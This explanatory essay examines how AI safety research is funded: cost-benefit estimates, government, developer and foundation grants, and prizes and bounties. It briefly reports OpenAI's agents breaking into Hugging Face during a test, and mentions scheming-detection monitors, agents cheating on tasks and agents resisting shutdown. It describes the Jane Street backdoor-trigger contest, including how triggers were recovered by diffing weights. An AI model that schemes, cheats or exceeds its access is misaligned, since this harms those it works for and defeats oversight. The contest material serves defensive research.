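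Nobody knows whether more spending on safety research would reduce the risk of catastrophe. Researchers can measure whether a training method makes a small model less deceptive, as Chen and colleagues did, but no accepted method converts such a score into a lower probability of catastrophe. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum post *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (orders of magnitude, or factors of ten) asks what Jones assumed about risk reduction per dollar, and adds that many people who work on reducing the risk accuse one another of increasing it. In Jones's model, more spending always lowers the risk. Lashkari, in *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI’s Existential Risk?”*, also finds huge uncertainty in the inputs but thinks economists should not abandon an important problem for lack of data. That is a fair reason to attempt the calculation,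 but it doesn't make the result a reliable guide to a budget.

Jones's x covers anything that lowers the risk, not only research. His slides mention slowing AI development and concentrating on narrow systems, such as those for medical research. Slower development could cost a society several percent of its income, much as the pandemic did, even if it made no grants. Quoting 1 percent of GDP as the proper budget for AI safety research therefore assumes that research is the best use of all that money.

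Research could not easily absorb so much money. The six-person detector project described earlier costs $4 million over two years, or about $330,000 per researcher per year including computing power. At that rate, $310 billion a year would pay for more than 900,000 researchers. DT Next's *Future-proofing* (2025), a reprinted New York Times column, cites an estimate that the world spent a little over $100 million on reducing existential risk from AI in the previous year. Trying to increase that figure several-thousandfold would mostly bid up salaries at first, and many companies would be ready to relabel their existing work as safety research. Spending on computing power could grow faster, but only if enough people had good experiments to run.

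The model also has a single person who pays, benefits and decides, so it cannot show who should pay. A young person has more years to lose than an old one, and giving up the same percentage of income is harder for someone poor. The model also leaves out competition. Jones told Gilson that each AI company faces a prisoner's dilemma, in which slowing down alone does little to remove the danger and each can tell itself that it is safer than the others. Chevalier (2025), in *Existential AI risk*, finds Jones's central conclusion hard to dispute but notes that he does not say who would spend the money. She proposes extending the model so that each national government spends on behalf of its own citizens. Jones ends by asking whether governments should tax AI chips to fund safety research.

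### The ordinary cost-benefit case

Shulman and Thornley ask whether particular measures are worth their cost. They consider a package for the United States that would reduce the risk of nuclear war, pandemics and AI disasters over ten years, and estimate that it would cost less than $400 billion. They assume that the package would lower the chance of a global catastrophe, which they define as an event that kills at least 5 billion people, by at least 0.1 percentage points.

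With fewer than 9 billion people in the world, each American's chance of dying in such a catastrophe is at least five in nine. Lowering the chance of a catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points therefore saves about 181,500 of 330 million American lives on average. Valued at $7 million each, the low end of the Department of Transportation's range, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion. Shulman and Thornley then assume that the government pays the full cost at the start and sees the benefit only after ten years. Discounting the benefit at 7 percent a year reduces it to $646 billion, still comfortably more than the cost. About 80 percent of the life-years saved would go to Americans already alive, so the package would still pass a cost-benefit test if later generations were ignored.

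Those assumptions are deliberately cautious. Shulman and Thornley think a reduction of 0.5 percentage points is more realistic. With that reduction, a value of $11.8 million per life and a discount rate of 3 percent, the package would be worth over 20 times its cost. This estimate excludes the lives the package would save abroad and the smaller disasters it would prevent.

The weak point is the assumption that the package would reduce the risk of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points. Shulman and Thornley defend it by saying that the package only has to prevent a catastrophe in one of every 1,000 worlds that fit the present evidence, and they admit that a full defence would take more space than they have. The figure also covers the whole package, and AI safety and governance account for at most $10 billion of the cost. Most of the rest goes to preventing pandemics, so the package could pass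 the cost-benefit test even if its AI component failed it.

On the same cautious assumptions, the $10 billion AI component is worth funding by itself if it has at least a 1-in-65,000 chance of preventing a global catastrophe. Someone who puts the risk from AI at 1 percent over the decade would have to believe that the money reduces that risk by about one part in 650 to justify the spending. That is still a guess, but it is much easier to accept than the one needed to support a budget of several percent of GDP.

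The two calculations rest on conflicting estimates of how much spending would reduce risk, so they are not independent support for the same conclusion. On Jones's baseline curve, $400 billion would lower the risk from AI by less than 0.005 percentage points, under a twentieth of the reduction Shulman and Thornley expect from their package against all three dangers. Even their $10 billion for AI would fail the cost-benefit test if Jones's curve is right, whereas their estimate implies that the curve greatly understates how much the first few billion dollars would reduce the risk.

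Shulman and Thornley expect the first dollars spent to achieve the most, partly because precautions overlap. In one of their examples, a dangerous pathogen has a 10 percent chance of escaping and then a 10 percent chance of causing an existential catastrophe, for a combined risk of 1 percent. Safer laboratories would halve the first chance, and early detection would halve the second. Either measure alone would reduce the combined risk by half a percentage point, but adding the other would reduce it by only another quarter of a point. If AI safety research works the same way, spending a few billion dollars could be an excellent investment while spending a hundred times as much would be a poor one.

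The case for a very large budget also depends on what else a society is paying to prevent. Martin and Pindyck (2017), in *Death and Destruction*, describe a society that faces five possible catastrophes, each of which would be worth averting if it were the only one. It may still be right to avert only three, because paying to avert one leaves people poorer and makes the next sacrifice harder to bear. This matters little for Shulman and Thornley's package, which would cost roughly 0.13 percent of American GDP a year. But a country that spent 15.8 percent of its income on each of AI risk, pandemics and nuclear war would give up nearly half of that income.

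## Grants from governments, developers and foundations

Safety researchers outside the large AI companies get most of their money as grants, and foundations now give far more than anyone else. The sums have changed quickly. In 2025 a New York Times column put the world's yearly spending on AI's existential risk at a little over $100 million. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* puts the foundation's commitments for 2026 at over $1 billion.

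### How a grant works

The Alignment Project is a fund that the UK AI Security Institute runs with other governments, companies and charities. Its first round followed the usual steps. Researchers sent in outlines by 10 September 2025, the deadline given in the institute's *How to apply*. There were more than 800 outlines, from 466 institutions in 42 countries, according to the institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. Staff assessed each for relevance, feasibility, originality, practical use and the team's ability. They invited 101 applicants to write full proposals and helped them with plans and budgets. Expert reviewers and a moderation board then picked 60, and the winners were announced on 20 February 2026.

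Funders made all those decisions before anyone had done the research. This is the first standard weakness of grants. Funders have to choose projects based on plans and reputations, while applicants often know more about their chances of success and have little reason to disclose their doubts. The second weakness is that researchers keep the money whatever they find, so a team whose idea has quietly failed loses little by continuing until the grant runs out.

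Funders can make part of a grant conditional. Resolution, a new non-profit that works on alignment theory, has a $160 million grant from Coefficient Giving, of which $108 million is unconditional, according to Resolution's *Announcing our USD160M grant from Coefficient Giving*. The other $52 million depends on how well Resolution hires and how much computing power it needs. These conditions limit waste if the organisation fails to grow, but they don't tie the money to research results.

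Grants still fund most basic research because it seldom has the clear winning criterion that a prize needs. In one of the 60 British-backed projects, the economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris and their colleagues are studying, among other things, what happens when designers build an AI system to remember some things and forget others. A large part of that research is working out what a good answer would look like, so a funder would struggle to write the terms of a prize for it.

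A grant's value can also take years to appear. In 2019 Coefficient Giving gave $250,000 to a summer programme that some Stanford students ran as a side project. The programme became MATS, which trains AI safety researchers. According to Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), MATS now runs several cohorts a year of around 100 people and reports that over 80 percent of its alumni work full-time in the field. But the foundation chose this example from a decade of grants, and the letter does not include a count of the speculative grants that failed.

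### Governments

The Alignment Project started in July 2025 with £15 million and had grown to £27 million by February 2026, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. Its grants range from £50,000 to £1 million and average about £450,000. Amazon's cloud business offered up to £5 million in computing credits on top of the cash grants, according to the UK government's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development*. Canada's AI Safety Institute is contributing up to $1 million for Canadian research, according to CIFAR, the research institute that handles the money.

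The Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* promised a second round for the summer of 2026. The AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project* now calls a similar programme unlikely in 2026, although the institute expects to offer other academic grants. When funding stops and starts, a university group that hired people for a one-off project has to find their next salaries elsewhere, and the headline total does not include that cost.

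The British institute's Challenge Fund is worth £5 million in total, with £50,000 to £200,000 for each project, according to Turner's *UK Gov Launches £5M Challenge Fund to Strengthen AI Security*. The £59 million from Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency for AI with mathematical guarantees is more than the institute's two schemes combined.

American and European grant budgets are harder to determine, so any worldwide total leaves out an unknown amount of public money. Founders Pledge, a charity that advises donors, describes the American and British testing institutes and the European Union's AI Office as small teams that must subcontract or rely on outside experts to fulfil even their basic mandates. It says regulators have the authority to test frontier models but not yet the means to do it well. Founders Pledge made five grants in the first half of 2026, some of them to help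 fill that gap, so donors are paying for part of a job that governments have taken on.

### Developers

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI set up the AI Safety Fund with several philanthropists in October 2023. The Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund* puts the fund's size at a little over $10 million. The Meridian Institute, an outside non-profit, ran the fund until it announced its own closure in June 2025. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry association founded by the same four companies, then took over.

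In December 2025 the Frontier Model Forum announced 11 grants from its AI Safety Fund, worth more than $5 million in total, about a year after the fund called for proposals. According to the Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*, over 100 teams competed for them. One grant went to Apollo Research, for monitors that detect scheming by AI agents from their outward behaviour, and another to Morgan State University, to compare how people perform in cybersecurity with and without AI tools. The Forum will spend the rest of the fund's money on narrow projects.

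Developers also provide support other than cash. Thinking Machines Lab's *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) offers up to $50,000 in credits for the company's model-retraining service. OpenAI's Safety Fellowship, which runs from September 2026 to February 2027, gives outside researchers a stipend, technical support and access to the company's models, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI Launches Safety Fellowship to Fund External AI Research* (2026).

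A much larger pledge from OpenAI should be counted separately because it pays for little research. The Straits Times' *OpenAI commits US$1 billion to cyberdefence effort amid AI safety scrutiny* (2026) describes $1 billion in AI tools, training and technical aid for operators of essential services, starting in the United States. The pledge may well prevent harm, but it mostly puts existing products to use.

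### Foundations

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, gets most of its money from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. In 2024 it committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and building up the field. In 2025 it committed $351 million, of which $157 million went to technical safety research. In August 2026 alone it committed $352 million.

A commitment can also cover several years of spending. Coefficient Giving has recommended over $70 million to fund two years of work at Redwood Research, a laboratory that studies how to keep control of AI systems that might be working against their users. A $68 million grant to Epoch AI, which publishes data on AI progress, covers three years.

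The OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit, owns 26 percent of OpenAI. Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation’s $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026) values that stake at about $130 billion. The foundation gave away only $7.6 million in 2024. In March 2026 its chair, Bret Taylor, said in *Update on the OpenAI Foundation* that it expected to invest at least $1 billion over the following year.

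That $1 billion covers medical research, jobs, AI "resilience" and community programmes, so it is not all for AI safety. The first medical grants came to $100 million, and OpenAI Foundation's *Update on the People-First AI Fund* counts another $50 million for community groups towards the same total. Zaremba, in *Resilience in the age of AI*, reports that the Foundation was finalising more than $130 million in resilience grants, shared among model safety, cybersecurity, the effect of AI on young people, and protection against engineered pandemics. The pandemic work can include better masks and cleaner indoor air, which may be excellent purchases but do not make AI systems safer.

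### What the sums add up to

| Fund | Headline sum | Period | What the sum includes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment Project | £27m | First round, 2025–26 | Government, company and foundation money together |
| AI Safety Fund | Over $10m | Since October 2023 | Money from four developers and several philanthropists |
| Coefficient Giving | Over $1bn | Commitments expected in 2026 | Security and training as well as research; some grants last years |
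| OpenAI Foundation | At least $1bn | Year from March 2026 | Medicine, jobs and community groups as well as AI risk |

Adding up such figures counts some dollars twice. The OpenAI Foundation's giving for 2024 included $1 million for the AI Safety Fund, so both totals include that money. Schmidt Sciences, a foundation with its own safety programme, supports both the AI Safety Fund and the Alignment Project. Resolution will pass on a small part of its grant to other researchers, who may report it as new funding.

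The *AI safety funder bulletin* collects estimates for 11 philanthropic funders, which total roughly $550 million for 2025 and $1.8 billion for 2026. The bulletin notes that its numbers are often best guesses and that some money is counted more than once, though not enough to change the overall picture. One of the bolder guesses is that donors advised by Longview Philanthropy will give $350 million, which comes from doubling the growth in Longview's running total over six months. Longview's giving also covers nuclear risk, according to its *Join 2000 people donating through the ECF*. The bulletin tentatively estimates $250 million for the OpenAI Foundation.

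Even $1.8 billion in philanthropic funding for the year is small compared with what developers spend. Anthropic's operating costs were about $17 billion in the first half of 2026. At that rate, the philanthropic total would equal about 5 percent of its annual operating costs, and several other companies spend on a similar scale.

Philanthropists already give more per year to AI safety than Shulman and Thornley proposed, which was at most $10 billion over ten years. They give less than 2 percent of the $100 billion a year that Jones called straightforward to justify. Research has grown less than funding since 2025 because some of the increase pays for higher salaries. Coefficient Giving encourages its grantees to raise pay to compete for talent, and Resolution says it pays well above academic and non-profit norms.

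### Whether developers' money compromises independence

A researcher who depends on a developer's grants may hesitate to embarrass that developer. Even without being told to, the researcher may choose a topic the company likes or soften a conclusion in the hope of another grant.

OpenAI says in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* that its £5.6 million for the Alignment Project does not influence how the project selects proposals and only increases the number it can fund. This is a real safeguard against company influence, since reviewers working for a government institute had already vetted the applications and OpenAI supplied only about a fifth of the money. The safeguard is incomplete because Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon are also backers, and the advisory board includes a researcher from Google DeepMind. It also doesn't address researchers' hopes of a later job or of access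 to a company's unreleased models, which a government cannot provide. The AI Safety Fund has less protection than before because the companies' own association now manages it.

The second weakness of grants, that researchers keep the money whatever the result, also protects their independence. They can publish an unwelcome result without losing the money, which a tester whose fee depended on the client's satisfaction could not do. Long grants protect researchers more than short ones because the next application is further away.

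Money from a separate foundation is the more obvious way to protect the independence of outside scrutiny. In July 2026, during a test, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI brought in Redwood Research to help investigate, and Redwood could draw on Coefficient Giving's money. But Stan (2026) argues in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that outside scrutiny of frontier AI increasingly depends on the market value of the companies developing it, because so much of the expected new philanthropy would come from their shares.

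This matters more if the donor still holds the shares. If a founder sells shares after a stock market listing and gives the cash to a foundation, that money no longer depends on the company's value. The OpenAI Foundation still holds its shares in OpenAI. If bad news about OpenAI's models reduced the company's value by 10 percent, the Foundation would lose about $13 billion on paper, or 100 times the resilience grants it was finalising. The Foundation describes itself as a separate corporation that operates independently, but Taylor has also chaired OpenAI since 2023. This conflict of interest is not evidence that any grant has been changed, but it is a good reason for the groups that investigate OpenAI to get their money from somebody else.

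### Whether there are too few grantmakers

Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, expects AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI complete their planned listings. This is a projection, not a commitment. Anthropic's seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80 percent of their wealth, and some of its employees also hold valuable shares. Most of the money would surely go to causes other than AI safety, but 5 percent would be $2 billion a year, which would more than double what philanthropists now give to the field.

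The *AI safety funder bulletin* lists about 109 full-time staff across its 11 funders, 70 of them at Coefficient Giving, which works out at over $16 million of expected grants per person in 2026. It lists two AI safety staff at the OpenAI Foundation, or $125 million of expected grants each. Coefficient Giving says staff time is the main limit on its impact. It also has trouble hiring, because some candidates think they could do as much good on a developer's safety team, where they might earn millions of dollars a year.

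The limit has proved fairly flexible, though. In March 2026 Berger warned that his foundation's AI giving might not rise dramatically that year, partly because its staff might spend their time helping to start new organisations. Within months, that giving was on course to nearly triple. The foundation made larger grants and cut steps from its approval process, so a typical grant now needs active sign-off from only one person besides the investigator. It took 12 days from the first conversation to approve $10 million for the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman, who is setting up an institute to draw leading mathematicians into AI safety. At the present ratio of money to staff, giving another $2 billion a year would take roughly 120 more grantmakers. That is a lot for a small field, but Coefficient Giving alone planned to hire about 70 people across all its causes in 2026.

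Resolution's grant took only six weeks from the first conversation to confirmation, but it left a large decision to one foundation. Pirate Wires' *Resolution lands 160m commitment* (2026) dates the organisation's founding to June and the announcement to July. Its leader, Geoffrey Irving, was well known in the field and had been chief scientist at the AI Security Institute. Still, the foundation's decision moved more than four times as much money as the Alignment Project's reviewers distributed among 60 teams. If the foundation misjudges which ideas are promising, few other funders are large enough to correct the mistake. Adding independent funders would reduce this risk much more than hiring more people into the same organisation.

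Donors can also give some money without a new grantmaker. The Alignment Project turned down 41 of the 101 proposals it had helped develop, and a donor could have used the existing reviews to fund the best of the rejected proposals, much as OpenAI did when it joined. Prizes and other pull funding also let donors spend without choosing recipients beforehand. Neither approach solves the problem Coefficient Giving reports, that promising projects outnumber the people available to work on them, and a larger grants team would face the same shortage.

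### Whether donations replace company spending

Suppose a foundation spends $10 million on a method for catching AI agents that cheat on their tasks. Developers want that method too, because customers dislike agents that cheat. If there is a 60 percent chance that a company would have paid for the same work a year later, the grant adds only $4 million of research in expectation, an effect economists call crowding out. The rest gets the work done a year earlier, and perhaps published when the company would have kept the method to itself. It also saves the company's shareholders an expense.

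OpenAI replies that developers have the advantage in work that needs frontier models and a lot of computing power, while independent teams are better placed to explore conceptual and theoretical ideas that don't fit any company's plans. OpenAI has an interest in saying this, but it is consistent with Delaney and colleagues' finding that developers published hardly anything on several topics without an obvious commercial use.

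The Alignment Project's grants vary in how likely a company would have been to fund the same work. A company would probably not have paid the economists to study memory and incentives. Another grant went to a Stanford team led by Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli, which is testing a way to make the outcome of AI training more predictable. The team will also check whether a change to the model's design makes training faster and improves performance. If it does, developers will want the change whatever its effect on safety, and might well have funded the research themselves.

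Some funders ask applicants whether their research would happen without a grant. The AI Security Institute's *AISI Challenge Fund* requires proposals for research that would not. Applicants have an incentive to claim this, and the claim is hard to check because companies don't publish their plans for future projects. A funder can get a better idea by asking whether a developer could sell the result and whether it already employs people on the problem.

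Companies may also cut their own safety work before they fund outsiders. The Next Web's *OpenAI launched a safety fellowship* contrasts the fellowship with the teams OpenAI had dissolved: superalignment in May 2024, AGI Readiness in October 2024 and Mission Alignment in February 2026. OpenAI had once pledged a fifth of its computing power to superalignment. Dissolving a team does not prove that spending fell, since its members may do similar work elsewhere in the company. But six months of stipends for outsiders cannot replace permanent staff with access to unreleased models. Without figures for in-house safety spending before and after, nobody outside a company can tell whether its grants add to its own research or replace it.

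### From salaries to computing power

Grants have mostly paid for people. The six-person detector project described earlier would spend $3 million on salaries over two years and $1 million on computing power. If each researcher also supervised ten AI agents running day and night, at the $4 an hour that Chen and colleagues reported, the sixty agents would cost about $2.1 million a year in model usage, or $4.2 million over the project. The total would rise from $4 million to $8.2 million, and the share spent on salaries would fall from 75 percent to 37 percent. These figures exclude the extra chips the agents would need to run their experiments.

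Resolution plans to buy model usage for "semiautomated reasoning" and chips for small and medium-sized experiments, though it rules out large training runs. Coefficient Giving encourages its grantees to ask for bigger computing budgets.

The change would slightly ease both standard weaknesses. A funder can pay for three weeks of agents' work to test an idea and stop if the early results are poor, which would be impractical with a hired researcher. Agents also make large sums easier to spend while skilled people are scarce. But their results still need checking, and if a laboratory runs ten times as many experiments without hiring anyone, its researchers may spend most of their time checking them.

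It would also shift money from researchers' salaries to the companies that sell frontier models. A foundation that funds automated safety research would be one of the developers' customers, and a laboratory that investigates a developer might depend on that developer's models to do the work.

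## Prizes and bounties

A prize spares the funder from choosing a team before the research begins, as a grantmaker must.

An inducement prize has a target that the funder states in advance. For example, the computer scientist Andy Konwinski has promised $1 million for the first open-source AI to score above 90 percent on a programming test. The first round had 616 teams, according to Konwinski (2025), *K Prize round one closed; what's next*. Other prizes reward work that already exists. In 2023 Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, gave $75,000 to the Forecasting Research Institute for a tournament on existential risk that the institute had already run. Such an award encourages research only if people expect more awards like it. A bounty offers smaller sums for many separate results. Software companies pay bounties to outsiders who report security flaws.

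### When a prize beats a grant

In *AI safety prizes*, Delaney (2026) recommends prizes when nobody can predict who will win, the funder can say exactly what it wants, and a judge can easily tell whether an entry succeeds.

If the funder already knows who would do the work best, a grant is better than a prize. The team can start at once and doesn't need a large reward to make up for the risk of losing. Coefficient Giving was in roughly that position when it backed Resolution, whose leader was well known in the field. Prizes help when the best team is little known, or when researchers have good reasons to expect success but can't prove them in an application.

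Delaney thinks the most promising targets are tools for checking what AI chips are doing. One example is a device that lets a data centre run existing models but not train new ones. It is a promising target because engineers can specify its cost and performance in detail. He also suggests a supervision prize in which entrants would use a weak model to catch a stronger one's malicious actions, with a minimum success rate and a limit on computing power. He is pessimistic about writing such terms for alignment, and thinks policy research is a poor fit because judges would disagree about what counts as good.

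Checking a mathematical proof is usually much easier than finding it, and a programming test can be almost as easy to mark. Konwinski collects his test questions after entries close, so no entrant can train a model on the answers. Research papers are harder to judge. The Center for Open Science's *Predicting Replicability Challenge Round 2 Results* reports that yearly scientific publications rose from just under 4 million in 2000 to over 10 million in 2024, while the number of reviewers did not keep pace. AI-written papers could make this gap much worse, and a large cash prize for the best paper would attract many of them.

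### Whether to enter

Suppose a team would have to spend $1 million for a 15 percent chance of winning a $10 million prize. The expected payment is $1.5 million, so the team should try if it can afford to lose its $1 million.

A team's 15 percent chance of winning depends on who else enters. If six equally good teams each have that chance, they spend $6 million in total, and there is a 90 percent chance that one of them wins. Each team has an expected profit of $500,000, which attracts more teams. If the newcomers only repeat what the others are doing, the overall chance stays at 90 percent. Once nine teams have entered, each has a 10 percent chance of winning and an expected profit of zero, and the additional $3 million of spending has not made it more likely that anyone wins.

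Delay also reduces the value of the prize to the team. If it discounts future money at 30 percent a year, it treats $1.30 next year as worth $1 today. A start-up whose investors demand high returns might do this. If the prize comes three years after the team spends its money, the expected payment is worth

15% × $10m ÷ 1.3³ = $0.68m

This is less than the $1 million cost, so the team stays out.

Delaney thinks AI's new philanthropists could easily fund more than twice as much by paying later, because their investments may grow quickly in the meantime. The arithmetic is right for a donor who earns 30 percent a year, since $4.6 million invested today would grow to $10 million in three years. But the team would still be offered the same $10 million prize it has just turned down.

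A reader objects in a comment on the essay that the funder gains only if it expects higher returns than the entrant does. The table applies this to the same team, showing the smallest prize that would cover the team's costs on average and how much the donor would have to invest now to pay it.

| When the prize is paid | Donor's yearly return | Team's discount rate | Smallest prize needed | Donor's investment today |
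|---|---|---|---|---|
| At once | Any | Any | $6.7m | $6.7m |
| After three years | 30% | 30% | $14.6m | $6.7m |
| After three years | 30% | 10% | $8.9m | $4.0m |
| After three years | 10% | 30% | $14.6m | $11.0m |

A donor who pays a prize later is in effect borrowing from the entrants. The loan is cheap only if the entrants discount future money at a lower rate than the donor does. If the two rates are equal, the donor gains nothing by waiting.

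A professor on a university salary cannot buy shares in a private AI company, and might accept a lower return than one of its founders expects. But many independent researchers have no savings and no one to lend them $1 million against a 15 percent chance of winning. High expected returns also come with risk. If the donor's shares collapse, the prize may disappear, and a sensible entrant allows for that. EA Forum's *Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* describes the contest as the successor to an AI competition from the Future Fund, a foundation that no longer exists. Delaney recommends putting prize money in an organisation with a very low risk of bankruptcy.

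A partial grant can make it worthwhile for the team to enter. If the funder gives the team $500,000 at the start, the team risks only the other $500,000 for a chance worth $680,000. But the funder then has to decide which teams deserve the grant, a decision the prize was meant to avoid.

### What earlier prizes achieved

The driving challenges run by DARPA, the American military's research agency, are a popular example of successful prizes. In 2004 DARPA offered $1 million for a driverless vehicle that could finish a desert course of about 150 miles, but no vehicle got further than about 7 miles. It doubled the prize for a second race in 2005. Five vehicles finished, and Stanford University's won. The Ansari XPRIZE, which opened in 1996, offered $10 million for a privately built crewed spacecraft that could reach space twice within two weeks. A team financed by Paul Allen, a co-founder of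 Microsoft, won it in 2004.

*Shaping AI's Impact on Billions of Lives* (Cuéllar, Dean and colleagues, 2024) lists these two among 18 inducement prizes. Twelve had been won, after a median of three years. One had paid a partial award, three were still open, and two had ended without a winner. Those two were a prize for cheap, accurate genome sequencing, which ran from 2006 to 2013, and Google's prize for a Moon landing, which ran from 2007 to 2018.

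Twelve of the 15 finished prizes had a winner. Cuéllar and colleagues present this as a high success rate, and it is, but they chose the 18 prizes on their list as examples, and 15 of the 18 come from one organisation, XPRIZE. Another row covers more than 300 competitions on Kaggle, a data science contest website. The list also doesn't show whether a winning entry was useful, or whether the sponsor chose a target that somebody was about to reach. Cuéllar and colleagues, who include Konwinski, were planning prizes of their own at the time.

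Supporters of prizes often point to how much the entrants spent. By the usual estimate, teams pursuing the Ansari X Prize spent over $100 million, more than ten times the $10 million it paid. Paul Allen alone put in more than $20 million. He could not have expected to recover that from the prize, so he must have had other reasons, such as an interest in spaceflight or the commercial value of the design. Some of the spending would probably have happened without the prize. Other teams' sponsors may have been buying publicity, and some engineers would otherwise have worked on other useful projects. Measuring the prize's effect would require comparing the field with a similar one that had no prize.

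It is hard to judge in advance whether a prize is needed. XPRIZE cancelled its genome prize because companies were already making sequencing much cheaper for commercial reasons. If XPRIZE had set an easier target in 2006, one of those companies might have won, and the prize would now count as a success.

Even if the Ansari prize did cause all $100 million of spending, the entrants and their backers bore most of the cost.

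Broader studies of prizes are less encouraging than the famous cases. In 2022 the research organisation Rethink Priorities looked into a very large alignment prize. It cited a 2015 analysis by the economic historian Zorina Khan, which found that many historical prizes were less successful than people commonly believe. It also cited an earlier review by its own global health team, which found only a weak link between the size of a cash prize and the prestige it brings, so a bigger prize may not bring much more attention.

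### What AI safety prizes have produced

The AI Alignment Prize paid for essays and papers. *From Announcement*, by Mowshowitz, Slepnev and Christiano, reports over 40 entries in the last two months of 2017. The three raised the total award from a planned $5,000 to $15,000. *Announcement*, by Mowshowitz and Slepnev, reports that the fourth round paid out $20,000 but received only 10 entries. One of the two first prizes went to Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant, who already worked on such problems for a living, so it probably paid for little extra research.

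In another contest, researchers proposed ways to make a model report what it knows even when a false answer would please its trainers more. The Alignment Research Center assessed 30 proposals from 25 people and paid $70,000 to eight of them, according to its *ELK First Round Contest Winners*. It planned to publish a counterexample alongside each proposal, so it was paying for good attempts that it did not consider solutions.

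The AI Alignment Awards offered up to $100,000 for ideas on two problems: how to stop a model from competently pursuing the wrong goal in a new setting, and how to design an AI agent that neither resists shutdown nor tries to cause it. A $75,000 grant from Open Philanthropy supported the contest, so even this prize depended on a grantmaker's decision. The contest received 118 submissions and gave seven final prizes of $5,000 to $16,000, totaling $61,000.

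The top award went to Elliott Thornley, a co-author of the cost-benefit study described earlier. He proved that, under certain assumptions, more useful agents try to prevent or cause their own shutdown in more situations. He then proposed a way to train agents that violate one of those assumptions. One judge called this "a great start". Another praised an $11,000 winner's understanding of the problem but said the proposal was not particularly promising. The contest achieved one of its aims, finding people who could think well about alignment, but the judges considered no entry worth $100,000.

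The Inverse Scaling Prize of 2022 had a more measurable target. Entrants had to submit important tasks on which larger language models perform worse than smaller ones, the reverse of the usual pattern. The organisers could run each task on models of several sizes and compare the scores. In one winning entry, the model was instructed to complete "Absence makes the heart grow" with the word "heavy". Larger models were more likely to ignore the instruction and write "fonder", apparently because they had memorised the proverb more thoroughly.

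*Inverse Scaling* (2023) reports that the contest drew 99 submissions over two rounds and awarded 11 prizes, all of them third prizes. *Inverse Scaling Prize Second Round Winners* explains that no entry met the grand prize's requirement of revealing a robust, major problem that would matter in the long run. A score could show that a model got worse with size, but people still had to decide whether the failure was important. Readers also found possible flaws in the winning tasks. In one test of logic, the correct answer was always "yes", so a model could score well without reasoning.

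A smaller interpretability contest had a target that needed less judgement. MIT CSAIL's *Challenges and Prizes* describes a test in which people used a research tool to identify flaws deliberately planted in an image classifier. With existing tools, they chose correctly from eight options 49 percent of the time. The organisers offered $4,000 and co-authorship of a report, and received four successful entries, one of which set a new record.

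### The hidden-trigger contest

In February 2026 the trading firm Jane Street and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel launched a contest with about $50,000 in prizes. Jane Street had trained three large models to behave normally unless a prompt contained a secret trigger, and entrants had to find the triggers. The task is a reasonable proxy for a real safety problem, since someone could hide a trigger in a model that a company or government then used.

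tushard, in *My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge*, passes on the official results. About 15 people solved a small warm-up model, three fully solved the first large model, and nobody fully solved the other two. The first large model's trigger was a starting position for the Game of Life, a mathematical game played on a grid. When someone typed a grid of full stops and capital Os, the model worked out the next position.

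saladino93, in *Looking for backdoors in Jane Street LLMs*, describes one route to that answer. After a month of testing prompts and studying the model's internal activity, this entrant turned to the weights on the last day. Subtracting the original model's weights from the altered ones showed what Jane Street had changed, and the changes responded strongly to text containing O and full stops. Another AI model then guessed the game. The entrant spent a few hundred euros, won nothing and claims no new method. The approach also relies on having a clean copy of the model, which an investigator might not have in a real case.

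The contest's most useful result may be that many motivated people failed to find two triggers that certainly existed. That is good evidence about the limits of present methods, and an ordinary research grant might not have tested them so widely. But some participants worked through a slow connection with a daily limit, so better access might have produced more solutions.

Judging would have been much harder if Jane Street had not known the answers. *Solving the Jane Street Dormant LLM Challenge* (2026) claims to have solved all three large models, while other entrants found strange behaviour that turned out to be unrelated to the triggers. Even the official answers were imprecise. The warm-up trigger was the first 15 digits of pi, but the model often reacted to any mention of pi. The organisers of a similar contest say in *A public $51.2K backdoor-recovery challenge* that they published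 a cryptographic commitment to the answer before the start, which keeps the answer hidden but lets entrants check afterwards that nobody changed it.

A prize can be expensive to set up even when entries are easy to check. According to zxsimon's *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models*, Jane Street apparently used 20,000 hours of chip time to train the models. At a plausible rental price of $2 an hour, that would cost $40,000, nearly as much as the prize money. The firm may recover some of this through recruitment. Jane Street's *Can you reverse engineer our neural network*, about a separate puzzle, suggests that anyone who can solve it might fit in well at the company.

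### Bounties for many small results

In a 2023 report on safety bounties, Rethink Priorities proposes paying members of the public, or outsiders a company trusts, to find harmful behaviour in AI models. Traditional software bounties attract roughly one participant for every $50 of prize money. By 2022, 22 people had each earned over $1 million through HackerOne, which runs such programmes.

OpenAI tried something similar in 2022 with a ChatGPT feedback contest, which drew 1,500 entries and awarded 20 prizes of $500 each in OpenAI credits. That is less than $7 in credits per entry, but one researcher told Rethink Priorities that none of the submissions had taught OpenAI anything valuable. The contest mostly produced more examples of known problems. The researcher blamed the design and would in future ask each entrant for several examples of the same fault, to help show whether it was widespread.

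Rethink Priorities suggests offering larger rewards when the rules are clearer. A bounty of up to $1 million could go to anyone who shows that a public model has a dangerous ability that independent testers have already defined. Rewards should stay below about $10,000 when a panel has to judge a wide range of faults. Trusted testers with access to a private model could earn up to $100,000 per result.

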